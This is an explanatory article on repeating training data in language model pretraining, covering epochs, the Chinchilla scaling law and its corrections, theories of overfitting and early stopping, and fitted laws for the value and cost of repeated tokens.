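# Repeated training data and what models learn from it

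## Epochs, unique data and why models see the same text again

Data repetition means training a model on the same examples more than once. For decades, this was the usual way to train a neural network. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly stopped doing it around 2020, when they had more text than they had the computing power to process. Computing power has since grown much faster than the supply of good text, and repetition has come back. Developers now have to decide how often to repeat data both in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses general text, and in fine-tuning, where they train the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

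### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, averaged over many tokens. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model assigned it a probability of one half and 3.0 if the probability was one in twenty.

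In each gradient step, the software works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss on one batch of text, and shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions. The next step uses the next batch. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. In a second epoch, the model trains on the same text again, usually in a new order, but earlier steps have already adjusted its parameters to that text.

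Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one. *BERT* (2018) reports that the model trained for a million steps on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 128,000 tokens per batch. That makes 128 billion tokens, or approximately 40 epochs over a corpus of 3.3 billion words. This figure may be too high, because the developers used sequences of only 128 tokens for 90% of the steps. If the batch stayed at 256 sequences, the total drops to about 43 billion tokens, or between 10 and 13 epochs.

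A model can reach a low loss on its training text by learning regularities that hold in other text too (generalisation) or by storing particular passages (memorisation). The training loss alone cannot distinguish the two, so developers keep some text out of training and measure the model's loss on it. As long as this held-out loss keeps falling, the model is still learning something that carries over to new text. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, define overfitting as beginning when the held-out loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. Memorisation can begin well before then, and a model may store a few passages word for word while its held-out loss is still improving.

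### Counting text

Four quantities describe a training run. The example in the table is a small model trained for four passes over a corpus of 1 billion tokens.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U | Unique tokens: the amount of distinct text available | 1 billion |
| R | Repeat count: how many times the model sees each example in all | 4 |
| D | Training tokens: everything the model processes, repeats included (R × U when the whole corpus repeats) | 4 billion |
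| N | Model size: the number of parameters | 200 million |

In this run, D/N is 20 training tokens per parameter, but the model has only 5 *unique* tokens per parameter. Mixing up the two ratios causes much confusion. Our World in Data (2026) uses "training data size" for U alone, so 100 photographs of birds count as 100 data points however often the learner reviews them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on historical Polish, gives both numbers for its model of 349 million parameters, which has 19.2 unique tokens per parameter and reads them twice, for a total of about 38 training tokens per parameter.

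Even U is less exact than it looks. Charton and Kempe point out that web text contains many copied sentences, paragraphs and sometimes whole documents, so a model trained for a single epoch still trains on some passages many times.

### The one-pass scaling law

Most work on repetition starts from a formula for training without it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation, roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, between a larger model and a longer run. The result is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

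L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss. E is the loss that remains however far the model and data are scaled, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on too little text. E, A, B, α and β are constants found by fitting the formula to the finished runs.

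The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the paper and found that the published values fitted them badly. Those values also implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, was trained on 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values added to the error. The corrected fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which brings the ideal back to around 20. At Chinchilla's size, the terms that shrink with model size and data are about 0.08 each, so neither is the obvious bottleneck.

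The 20-to-1 ratio has held up since. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but got a ratio of about 20 whichever counts they used. The scaling law's forecasts of loss are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the law describes the runs it was fitted to well but predicts poorly for runs with far more computation, and the error grows with the difference in computation.

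The formula assumes that every training token is new. R does not appear in it, so 1 billion tokens read four times and 4 billion tokens read once have the same D and the same predicted loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also relied on this assumption when they used the training loss to estimate the held-out loss. The estimate is fair during a single pass, when each batch is text the model has not seen, but not during a second. They noted that their runs covered less than one epoch and left repetition to later work, which has since produced several corrected versions of the law. Although the runs covered less than one epoch of the corpus as a whole, some sources in it were repeated. In its 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the main web collection 1.24 times, while covering only 13% of the available computer code.

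### Two ways to judge a repeated run

For the earlier model with 200 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, the law with corrected constants gives a loss of about 3.51 after one pass over that text. It gives about 3.08 after one pass over 4 billion tokens of fresh data, meaning unseen text from the same source. Both budgets are slightly below the range of the original runs, so these figures are only illustrative. A run that reads the 1 billion tokens four times would ordinarily have a loss between the two.

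The *continuation comparison* sets this repeated run against the single pass over the same text. The drop in loss below 3.51 is the gain from the extra passes, and a developer who has no other text needs little other information. The *fresh-data comparison* sets the repeated run against the equally long run on 4 billion different tokens, which takes the same computation. The amount by which the repeated run's loss exceeds 3.08 is the excess loss, which comes from repeating text instead of collecting more. It matters to anyone who could still get more text by buying it, scanning it or loosening a filter.

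Training on repeated text can give a better model than stopping after one pass, yet a worse one than training equally long on fresh text. Reports of success often cover only the first comparison. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues criticize the work on Galactica, a model for scientific text, for this. Galactica was trained for 4.25 epochs, and its held-out loss fell throughout, but its developers had no equally long run on fresh text to show how much worse repetition was. Muennighoff and colleagues made that comparison at 8.7 billion parameters. Held-out loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

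They also tested training beyond a single pass on a corpus of just 100 million tokens. By the Chinchilla law, the right model for one pass over that corpus has about 7 million parameters. Using more passes and larger models together cut the loss to less than half of what that model reached, though the best results took around 7,000 times the computation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this approach in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. When they trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens with ordinary settings, additional epochs lowered the held-out loss at first and later raised it.

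Either comparison needs separate runs to be fair. Developers usually shrink the gradient steps gradually over a run, on a schedule set in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model performs noticeably worse if it stops well before its schedule ends. Using the loss after the first epoch of a four-epoch run would therefore make a single pass look worse than it is, and the extra passes look more helpful than they are.

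A more basic problem with the fresh-data control is that a developer who is short of text has no fresh text to train on. Experimenters get around this by taking a small part of a large corpus and treating it as all the text they have. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, predicted the control's loss instead of training one. They fitted the Chinchilla law to single-pass runs, used it to predict the loss of each repeated run as if all its tokens were new, and attributed the difference from the actual loss to repetition. The method takes little compute, but any error in the fitted law carries over into the estimate.

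### From a hundred passes to one, and back

Early language models trained on the same text many times. Charton and Kempe give about 100 epochs for OpenAI's first GPT (2018), 40 for BERT and 20 for GPT-2 (2019). The GPT-2 number is a guess that later papers have repeated as fact. Komatsuzaki's *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) listed it as "Not reported (20 or 100)".

Komatsuzaki thought it wasteful to train language models for multiple epochs. Repeating data makes sense when examples are hard to come by, as with images that people must label by hand, but anyone could enlarge GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of web text by collecting more pages, whereas training the model cost tens of thousands of dollars. He trained a model of 45 million parameters for ten epochs on 45 million tokens, and the same model for one epoch on 450 million tokens. The single-epoch run needed 20,000 steps to reach the best loss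 that the ten-epoch run achieved in 65,000, a 3.3-fold speed-up. With a smaller model, of 18 million parameters, the speed-up was 1.9-fold.

This result is compatible with the 0.5% that Muennighoff and colleagues found, although it looks much worse for repetition. Komatsuzaki's model was trained on its text ten times instead of four, and it had one unique token per parameter instead of five. He also measured the difference in steps rather than loss. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that a small difference in loss can correspond to a large number of steps.

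Developers moved in the direction he recommended. GPT-2 was trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens. Charton and Kempe give figures of 300 billion for GPT-3 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, in 2024. During pretraining, such models saw most of the text once and a few specialised collections two or three times.

### How much text is left

The most recent full estimate of the supply of training text comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues start with the roughly 250 billion web pages that Google indexes. They assume about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimate 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. They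 then multiply what remains, because a model can be trained on the same text several times.

The "effective stock" of around 300 trillion tokens (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) estimated by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) therefore includes repeated use of the same text. They say that allowing for repetition enlarged their estimate by a factor of 2 to 5, so the stock of unique text would be about 60 to 150 trillion tokens. Repetition also helps to explain why their forecast changed. In 2022 the group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024; the revision put the median date for full use of the stock at 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The stock would run out sooner if developers trained small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Outsiders cannot easily check how close the industry is to using up the stock, because the developers of some leading models,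 including GPT-4, have not published the size of their datasets.

The growth rates are less uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Kim and colleagues use a figure of 3% a year for the growth of web text. Under the Chinchilla law, the ideal number of training tokens rises with the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. That is close to the 2.4-fold annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues measured in actual datasets up to 2024. At these rates, even a large error in the estimated stock of text changes the date it runs out by only a few years.

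Developers run short of good text well before they run out of text. For the model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers took most of their web text from Nemotron-CC, an open collection already sorted by quality. They repeated the best pages and the machine-written material for several epochs instead of using the large medium-quality pools. For some languages and periods, there is too little text to allow that choice. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a standard web collection, once filtered, holds on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. The corpus behind *Wieszcz-XIX* consists of Polish from before 1918, and it can grow only if someone finds and scans more.

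## Why extra passes help at first and hurt later

Enough passes over the same corpus lead to overfitting, so a developer who cannot add data has to decide when to stop training. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) tracked the held-out loss of an 85-million-parameter language model trained on corpora of 10 million to 100 million tokens. The loss reached its minimum after 9 to 14 passes and then rose.

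The usual explanation is that every example contains both signal, which also holds for other examples, and noise, which is specific to that example, such as a wrong date or an odd choice of words. Training fits the two at different speeds. They are hard to separate in a language model, but in linear regression they can be calculated exactly.

### Signal and noise in a single fact

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that has to learn separate "knowledge units". Each example gives the true value, θ, of exactly one unit, plus random noise with variance σ². A few units are common and most are rare. This set-up is called one-hot regression because the input is all zeros except for a 1 marking the unit.

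The learner starts with an estimate of zero for every unit. On each pass over the data, it moves each estimate part of the way towards the average of the reports on that unit, and the move is larger for units with more reports. If a unit occurs m times in the dataset, its expected squared error after R passes is

θ² · q^(2R) + (σ²/m) · (1 − q^R)²

where q is the share of the gap that remains after one pass. The first part shrinks with every pass. The second grows, because the average of m noisy reports is itself wrong, with variance σ²/m, and training moves the estimate towards that average and not towards the truth.

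Adding up all the units, weighted by how often they occur, gives a total error with three terms:

- *Unrepresented knowledge.* A model with N parameters has room for only the N most common units. Extra passes do nothing about the rest.
- *Knowledge not yet learned.* This term falls with every pass, except for units that never occur in the dataset.
- *Noise fitted.* This term rises with every pass.

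Suppose the true value is 1, the noise variance is 0.5, and each report closes 2% of the gap per pass. Then q is 0.98 for a unit with one report and 0.80 for a unit with ten.

| Passes | One report: not yet learned | One report: noise fitted | One report: total error | Ten reports: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.130 |
| 14 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
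| 54 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.050 |
| Endless | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The unit with one report reaches its lowest error, 0.33, after about 54 passes, and its error rises to 0.50 if training continues indefinitely. The unit with ten reports reaches its lowest error, 0.048, after about 14 passes and ends at 0.050. Overfitting therefore raises the first error by half and the second by only 5%. The damage falls mostly on facts with little evidence behind them, and repeating a report adds no new evidence.

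The number of passes has to suit all units at once. Stopping at 14, the best point for the well-documented unit, would leave the other unit with an error of 0.60, whereas going on to 54 barely raises the well-documented unit's error. Units that are both rare and weak are a reason to stop sooner. If the true value is 0.5 instead of 1, a unit with one report has its lowest error after 20 passes. Endless training leaves it with an error of 0.50, twice what it had before training.

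More noise also makes the best stopping point earlier. Raising σ² leaves the first two terms of the total error unchanged and increases the third, which always grows with more passes. Li and colleagues prove that the minimum can therefore move to fewer passes but never to more. For the unit with one report and a true value of 1, the minimum is at about 151 passes when the noise variance is 0.05 and at about 20 when it is 2. At a variance of 2, training indefinitely also leaves a larger error than not training at all.

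Li and colleagues use this result to explain a pattern in their language models. They repeated text from one of four domains within a larger mix of web text. Mathematics did best with five or six repeats and medical text with three or four, and across all their settings the best repeat count had a correlation of −0.944 with the lowest held-out loss. The theory predicts this if loss is a fair measure of noise. But there were only four domains, and held-out loss also includes whatever the model failed to learn. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found nearly the opposite when they repeated whole corpora. Results for computer code, the most predictable of their seven sources, worsened most under heavy repetition, while results for books had not worsened at all by 16 passes.

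The theory predicts the effect of model size better. With the dataset fixed, a larger model has room for rarer and weaker units but gets no further reports on them, so beyond a certain size each added unit either moves the best stopping point earlier or leaves it unchanged. Yang and colleagues found the same trend in language models. The best number of passes over 100 million tokens fell from 21 to 6 as model size increased from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

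### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending a run near the lowest point of the held-out loss, while the training loss is still falling. In the example, stopping after 54 passes leaves the estimate two thirds of the way from zero to the single report. With ten reports, the best stopping point is 95% of the way to their average. The ideal fraction for m reports is θ²/(θ² + σ²/m), so an estimate should stay closer to its starting value when there is less evidence.

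Developers can get a similar effect with L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared the solutions that gradient descent passes through with those produced by penalties of different strengths. For a broad class of smooth problems, the ratio of the lengths of matching solutions is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. Within those limits, the two methods can still give noticeably different models.

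Their main results concern logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes or a no. Like language modelling, and unlike the one-hot example, it uses a logarithmic loss. Wu and colleagues study the case where some labels are wrong and the model has at least as many parameters as training examples. Such a model can match every training label, including the wrong ones. Once it does, it can lower the training loss further just by enlarging its parameters, which pushes its predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1.

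In the one-hot example, endless training could add no more than σ²/m to a unit's error, but when a model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer, the harm has no limit. Suppose the answer to a question is yes four times in five, and the only training example says yes. Repeated training drives the predicted probability of yes towards 1, and the loss on the remaining fifth of cases grows without bound. Wu and colleagues prove that the held-out loss of the fully trained model goes to infinity, while gradient descent stopped at the right moment approaches the true probabilities as the dataset grows. Early stopping also reduces the number of wrong answers. For a large class of problems, the number of examples it needs grows as a power of the problem's difficulty, while any method that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many.

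In these proofs, the best time to stop training depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice. Developers instead monitor the loss on held-out text, which leaves less of the scarce text for training. The best stopping point also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each gradient step shifts the parameters. Li and colleagues found that models overfitted after fewer repeats when the learning rate began to fall early in the run. A constant rate allowed the most repeats, perhaps because the small late steps of a falling rate let the model fit individual examples more closely.

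### How many fresh examples a repeated dataset replaces

The error terms show when more passes start to raise the loss, but a developer may also want to know how much the earlier passes help. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ask how many fresh examples a single pass would need to match R passes over U examples. They divide that number by U and call the result the effective reuse rate. If four passes over 1,000 examples do as well as one pass over 3,000, the rate is 3. Each run uses its own best constant learning rate.

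Their main theorem is about linear regression with a fixed number of features, d, all of which vary enough in the data to be learnable. The loss above the unavoidable minimum is then approximately

A · exp(−2ληRU) + ησ²T/4 + σ²d/(2U)

Here η is the learning rate, λ the variance of the least variable feature, T the sum of all the feature variances, and A a constant that depends on the starting point. The first term is how far training still has to go. The second is step noise, which arises because each update follows a single noisy example and randomly shifts the estimates by an amount proportional to the learning rate. The third is the error that remains when a model fits the whole dataset perfectly, and only more data can reduce it.

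A longer run can cover the same distance in smaller steps. The best learning rate is close to ln(RU)/(2λRU), so the step noise falls almost in inverse proportion to the total number of updates, whether the examples are new or repeated. While step noise is the largest error, a repeated pass is therefore worth nearly as much as a pass over new examples, and the reuse rate is close to R.

After enough passes, the step noise sinks below the third term and further passes achieve nothing. After a single pass, step noise exceeds that term by a factor that grows with the logarithm of U. The rate therefore levels off at

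(T/d) / (4λ) · ln U

which is a quarter of the ratio between the average and the smallest feature variance, multiplied by the logarithm of the dataset size. Larger datasets can be repeated more, but the effect is slow. Going from a million examples to a billion raises the ceiling by half.

In this theorem, extra passes eventually stop helping but never hurt. The number of features stays fixed as the dataset grows, so no feature depends on just one or two examples. The learning rate is also chosen separately for each number of passes.

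Yan and colleagues also study a case closer to language, in which the labels contain no noise and feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. Here repetition stops helping for a different reason, because some features never occur in the dataset and the model can't learn them from more passes. The ceiling grows as a power of U instead of its logarithm. In one simulation, the theory predicted an exponent of 2/7, or 0.286, and the fitted value was 0.279. At that rate, ten times the data nearly doubles the ceiling.

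Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, reached a similar conclusion with noisy labels. In their model, the variance of the kth feature falls as k^(−a), and its contribution to the answer falls as k^(−b). When a is larger than b, much of what there is to learn lies in rare features, and reused data reduce the error at the same rate as fresh data for up to about U^(a/b − 1) passes over U examples. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, this gives roughly 10 passes for a thousand examples and 100 for a million, ignoring constant factors. Those factors matter because the theorem would still hold if each repeated example were worth half a fresh one.

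When b is larger than a (but less than a + 1), common features account for most of the answer, and Lin and colleagues show that one well-tuned pass reaches the best rate that longer training could give. This weakens another theorem by Li and colleagues, in which the best number of passes grows as U^(a/b) when model and dataset grow together. Their proof assumes that b is larger than a, and their learner makes one update per pass. Ordinary training that updates after each example makes U updates per pass, so at the same step size their optimum would come before the end of the first pass.

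Yan and colleagues' result also depends on the learning rate schedule. The logarithm comes from keeping the rate constant. If the rate falls during the run, a single pass can already come within a constant factor of the best possible error, and the ceiling no longer rises indefinitely with dataset size.

### The check on language models

To test the prediction, Yan and colleagues trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on each of five sets of web text, ranging from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. As a control, they trained the same model for one pass on 200 billion tokens. For each point in a repeated run, they looked up how much fresh text the control had needed to reach the same loss. With a constant learning rate, one run can provide these figures for every number of passes.

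For roughly the first five passes, the reuse rate rose almost as fast as the number of passes. The saturation point, where the rate first drops below 75% of the number of passes, followed 0.80 · log U + 5.21 across the five corpora, where U is the corpus size in billions of tokens, with a correlation of 0.97. If the logarithm is natural, as in the theory, this gives 3.9 passes for 0.2 billion tokens and 5.8 for 2 billion. In the scaling law that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, the value of repetition depends only on the number of passes, so corpus size has no such effect.

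A second set of runs, on four of the corpora, ended with a falling learning rate, as real training runs usually do. The saturation point again rose with the size of the corpus, but much more steeply, from about 1.5 passes to 6.9 over the same range of sizes. The evidence that larger corpora saturate after more passes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of passes.

Other experiments on corpus size disagree. When Yang and colleagues enlarged their corpus from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the number of passes with the lowest loss fell from 14 to 9. In the mixed-data runs of Li and colleagues, the amount of unique text in the repeated domain was almost uncorrelated with the best repeat count (0.018). The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. A repeated token can lose a quarter of its value long before the loss stops falling, and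 corpus size need not affect both points in the same way. Yang and colleagues also used smaller corpora and no penalty on large parameters, while Yan and colleagues used larger corpora and a penalty. No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

### What linear models leave out

Extra passes can do more harm outside linear regression with squared error. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) examines a wider class of problems, in which the loss has a single valley but may have sharp corners. With n examples and a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, one pass gives the best possible guarantee, an error of order 1/√n. In the worst case, a second pass at the same learning rate raises the error to a level that does not shrink as n grows. Even the best learning rate for two passes guarantees only an error of order 1/n^(1/4).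 These are worst cases built for a proof, and a second pass does little harm to language models, but the result rules out a general theorem that a few repeats are safe.

Models can also overfit when every label is correct. Yang and colleagues found this in models built on randomly chosen features, where the error can rise late in training, at least when the model has exactly as many parameters as training examples. The part of the error that rises differs from one random choice of features to the next, so averaging several models' predictions partly cancels it out.

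All these theories assume that the features are fixed before training starts, which is their largest omission. In the one-hot example, learning one fact never helps with another. A neural network builds its own features as it trains, and a pattern it learns from common facts can help it with a fact that appears only once. Repetition may affect which features the network builds, and in some theories of neural networks, repetition determines whether they learn a task at all. The proofs also don't cover the usual optimisers for language models, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter.

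## How much a repeated token is worth when the whole corpus is repeated

Language models build their own features as they train, so theory alone cannot predict how much repeating a corpus harms their performance. Researchers estimate this effect by fitting formulas to the final losses of hundreds of small models that vary in size, corpus and repeat count. The three most relevant formulas all start from the Chinchilla law but account for repetition differently.

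### Counting repeats as less data

Muennighoff and colleagues assume that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate by

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

D′ is the "effective data", the amount of fresh text that would lower the loss as much as R passes over U tokens. It replaces D in the Chinchilla law. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Its best-fit value was 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

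| Passes | Effective data, in multiples of the corpus | Average value of a repeated token (fresh = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 |
| Endless | 16.4 | 0 |

The common advice that developers can train on a corpus up to four times with almost no harm to the model comes from the same experiments. In the largest comparison, which used models with 8.7 billion parameters, four passes gave the 0.5% higher loss mentioned earlier. The researchers also tested models with 4.2 billion parameters, each trained on 84 billion tokens in all, on 19 language tasks. Scores did not drop significantly until the models had gone through their text more than about four times. Muennighoff and colleagues kept this conclusion in the 2025 journal version.

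Their law discounts surplus parameters in the same way. It counts in full only as many parameters as the Chinchilla law would assign to a single pass over the corpus, and the value of any further parameters decays with a constant of 5.3. The constant for repeated tokens is 15.4, so surplus parameters lose their value sooner.

The formula's main weakness is that D′ never shrinks. The loss of real models can rise as passes accumulate, but predicted loss can only fall or level off. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this, and before fitting the constants they removed runs that had visibly got worse, which left 182. For models trained for 44 passes, the formula predicted a final loss far below the real one.

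No choice of constants can make the formula predict a higher loss than one pass over the same text would give, because the least a repeat can be worth is nothing. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs with a single pass over exactly the same tokens, and 21 of those runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

### Adding a penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues count every repeated token in full and charge for the repetition separately:

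L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P · (R − 1) · N/U

The last term is the penalty, which grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token, and is zero when R is 1. More passes lower the third term but raise the penalty, so the loss can fall and then rise.

They fitted the law to 153 runs on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. With P = 0.023, the law accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula fitted to the same runs. A longer version of the law, with separate exponents for R − 1, N and U, accounts for 99%. In that version the penalty grows as (R − 1)^1.7, so each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

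A formula can fit old runs well and still lead to poor training choices. Lovelace and colleagues therefore used each law to choose the best model size and number of passes for a given corpus and amount of computation, then trained the models. They scored the models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. For the Muennighoff law, they used constants fitted to the new runs.

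| Unique tokens | Computation (operations) | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff law | Lovelace law (long version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 280M parameters, 12 passes: 25.3 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.9 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.9 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 passes: 19.0 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.7 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.5 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 passes: 20.4 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.3 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.7 |

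The Lovelace law gave the best model each time. Its lead was small in the second row, where the three laws nearly agree. In the third row, with the same corpus and twice the computation, developers following either of the other laws would have ended up with a worse model than in the second row. The Lovelace law's choices also did best on 19 downstream tasks.

The form of the penalty seems to carry over to other experiments better than its size does. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, it again beat the effective-data formula, but P was 0.0029, about an eighth of the value on FineWeb. The two groups used different text, tokenisers and model designs, and nobody has worked out which difference matters. Stronger weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero, also cuts P by about 70%. A developer who uses the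 published value of P could therefore misjudge the penalty for repetition several-fold.

### Measuring value and cost directly

Both laws derive the effect of repetition from a fitted curve, whereas Chai and Xiong trained the controls. Their main experiment is a grid of 175 runs on web text, with five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes. For each model size, they also measured how the loss falls over a single pass as the amount of fresh text grows.

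They define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

where U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in one pass. If four passes over 1 billion tokens do as well as one pass over 3.4 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens have done the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, and η is 0.8. It is an average over all the repeats, so the last pass is worth less than η.

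A second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget. With more passes, the value depended heavily on the budget. With 5 training tokens per parameter, η fell from about 0.9 at two passes to zero or below at eight. With 300, it was still about 0.65 at eight passes.

Chai and Xiong call the point where η reaches one half the *critical epoch count*, and they found that it follows

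R_c ≈ 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

In the measurements, the halfway point was four or five passes for budgets of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and 10 to 12 passes at 300. It hardly changed with model size. It rises with the budget because the harm from repetition shrinks faster than the benefit of fresh text does. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues puts the halfway point at about 25 passes for every budget. Leaving out the worst cases was bound to make their estimate more favourable, and Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which makes repetition more harmful.

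The cost of repetition is the excess loss, which in the grid depends on one combination of counts:

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) · N/U

As in the short version of the Lovelace penalty, z here is the number of extra passes divided by the unique tokens per parameter. N includes the embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary. The excess loss is in bits per byte, which measures prediction error per byte of text and so allows comparisons between models with different tokenisers. At four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 in the units of loss used so far.

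For a model with 0.2 billion parameters and a corpus of 1 billion tokens, z is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 after four passes, and the excess loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. After sixteen passes, z is 3 and the excess loss is about 0.066. The critical epoch count is about six, so a repeated token is worth more than half a fresh token at four passes and less than half at sixteen.

Chai and Xiong trained a model similar to the one in this example, with about 0.25 billion parameters and the same amount of text. Its loss was 1.084 bits per byte after one pass, 1.007 after four, 0.999 after eight and 1.008 after sixteen. One pass over 4 billion fresh tokens gave 0.996. Four passes lowered the loss by 0.077 compared with one pass, but the result was still 0.012 higher than with fresh text. Sixteen passes took four times as much computation as four and ended at nearly the same loss.

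The example also shows why stopping after four passes cannot be a general rule. Muennighoff and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so four passes meant five unique tokens per parameter and a z of 0.6. A model four times as large would have a z of 2.4 after four passes over the same corpus and, under the formula, more than four times the excess loss.

### Why studies disagree about model size

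In some experiments, larger models tolerate less repetition, while in others size has almost no effect. Much of this disagreement arises because the experimenters held different things constant as they enlarged the model.

If the corpus stays the same, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so z rises. Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes on the same 1 billion tokens of web text, with a separate run for each number of passes. Five of the sizes reached a clear minimum:

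| Parameters | Passes at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

Three smaller models, from 14 million to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 passes. But the models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters were worse after 16 passes than after one.

The results differ when the corpus grows in proportion to the model. Chai and Xiong trained seven models, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On web text, the best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 at every size. On computer code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew, so the ratio of text to parameters does not fully determine the best number of passes.

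Developers who choose the number of passes on a small model can use the same number for a large one only if they also enlarge the corpus. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed a fixed pool of 100 million tokens into general web text and looked for the best repeat count at several model sizes. Using the best count for an 80-million-parameter model on a 520-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.85 for medical text and by 2.49 for legal text.

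The best number of passes may also grow with the size of the corpus. In the runs on 1 billion tokens, it was roughly 4.5 · (U/N)^0.51. If that relation also holds when U changes, a corpus four times as large allows about twice as many passes for the same model. Chai and Xiong's results give this some support, since all four models they trained on 4 billion tokens were still improving at eight passes. Yan and colleagues also found that repeats keep their value longer on larger corpora. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. For these models, making full use of a larger corpus generally takes both more parameters and more passes.

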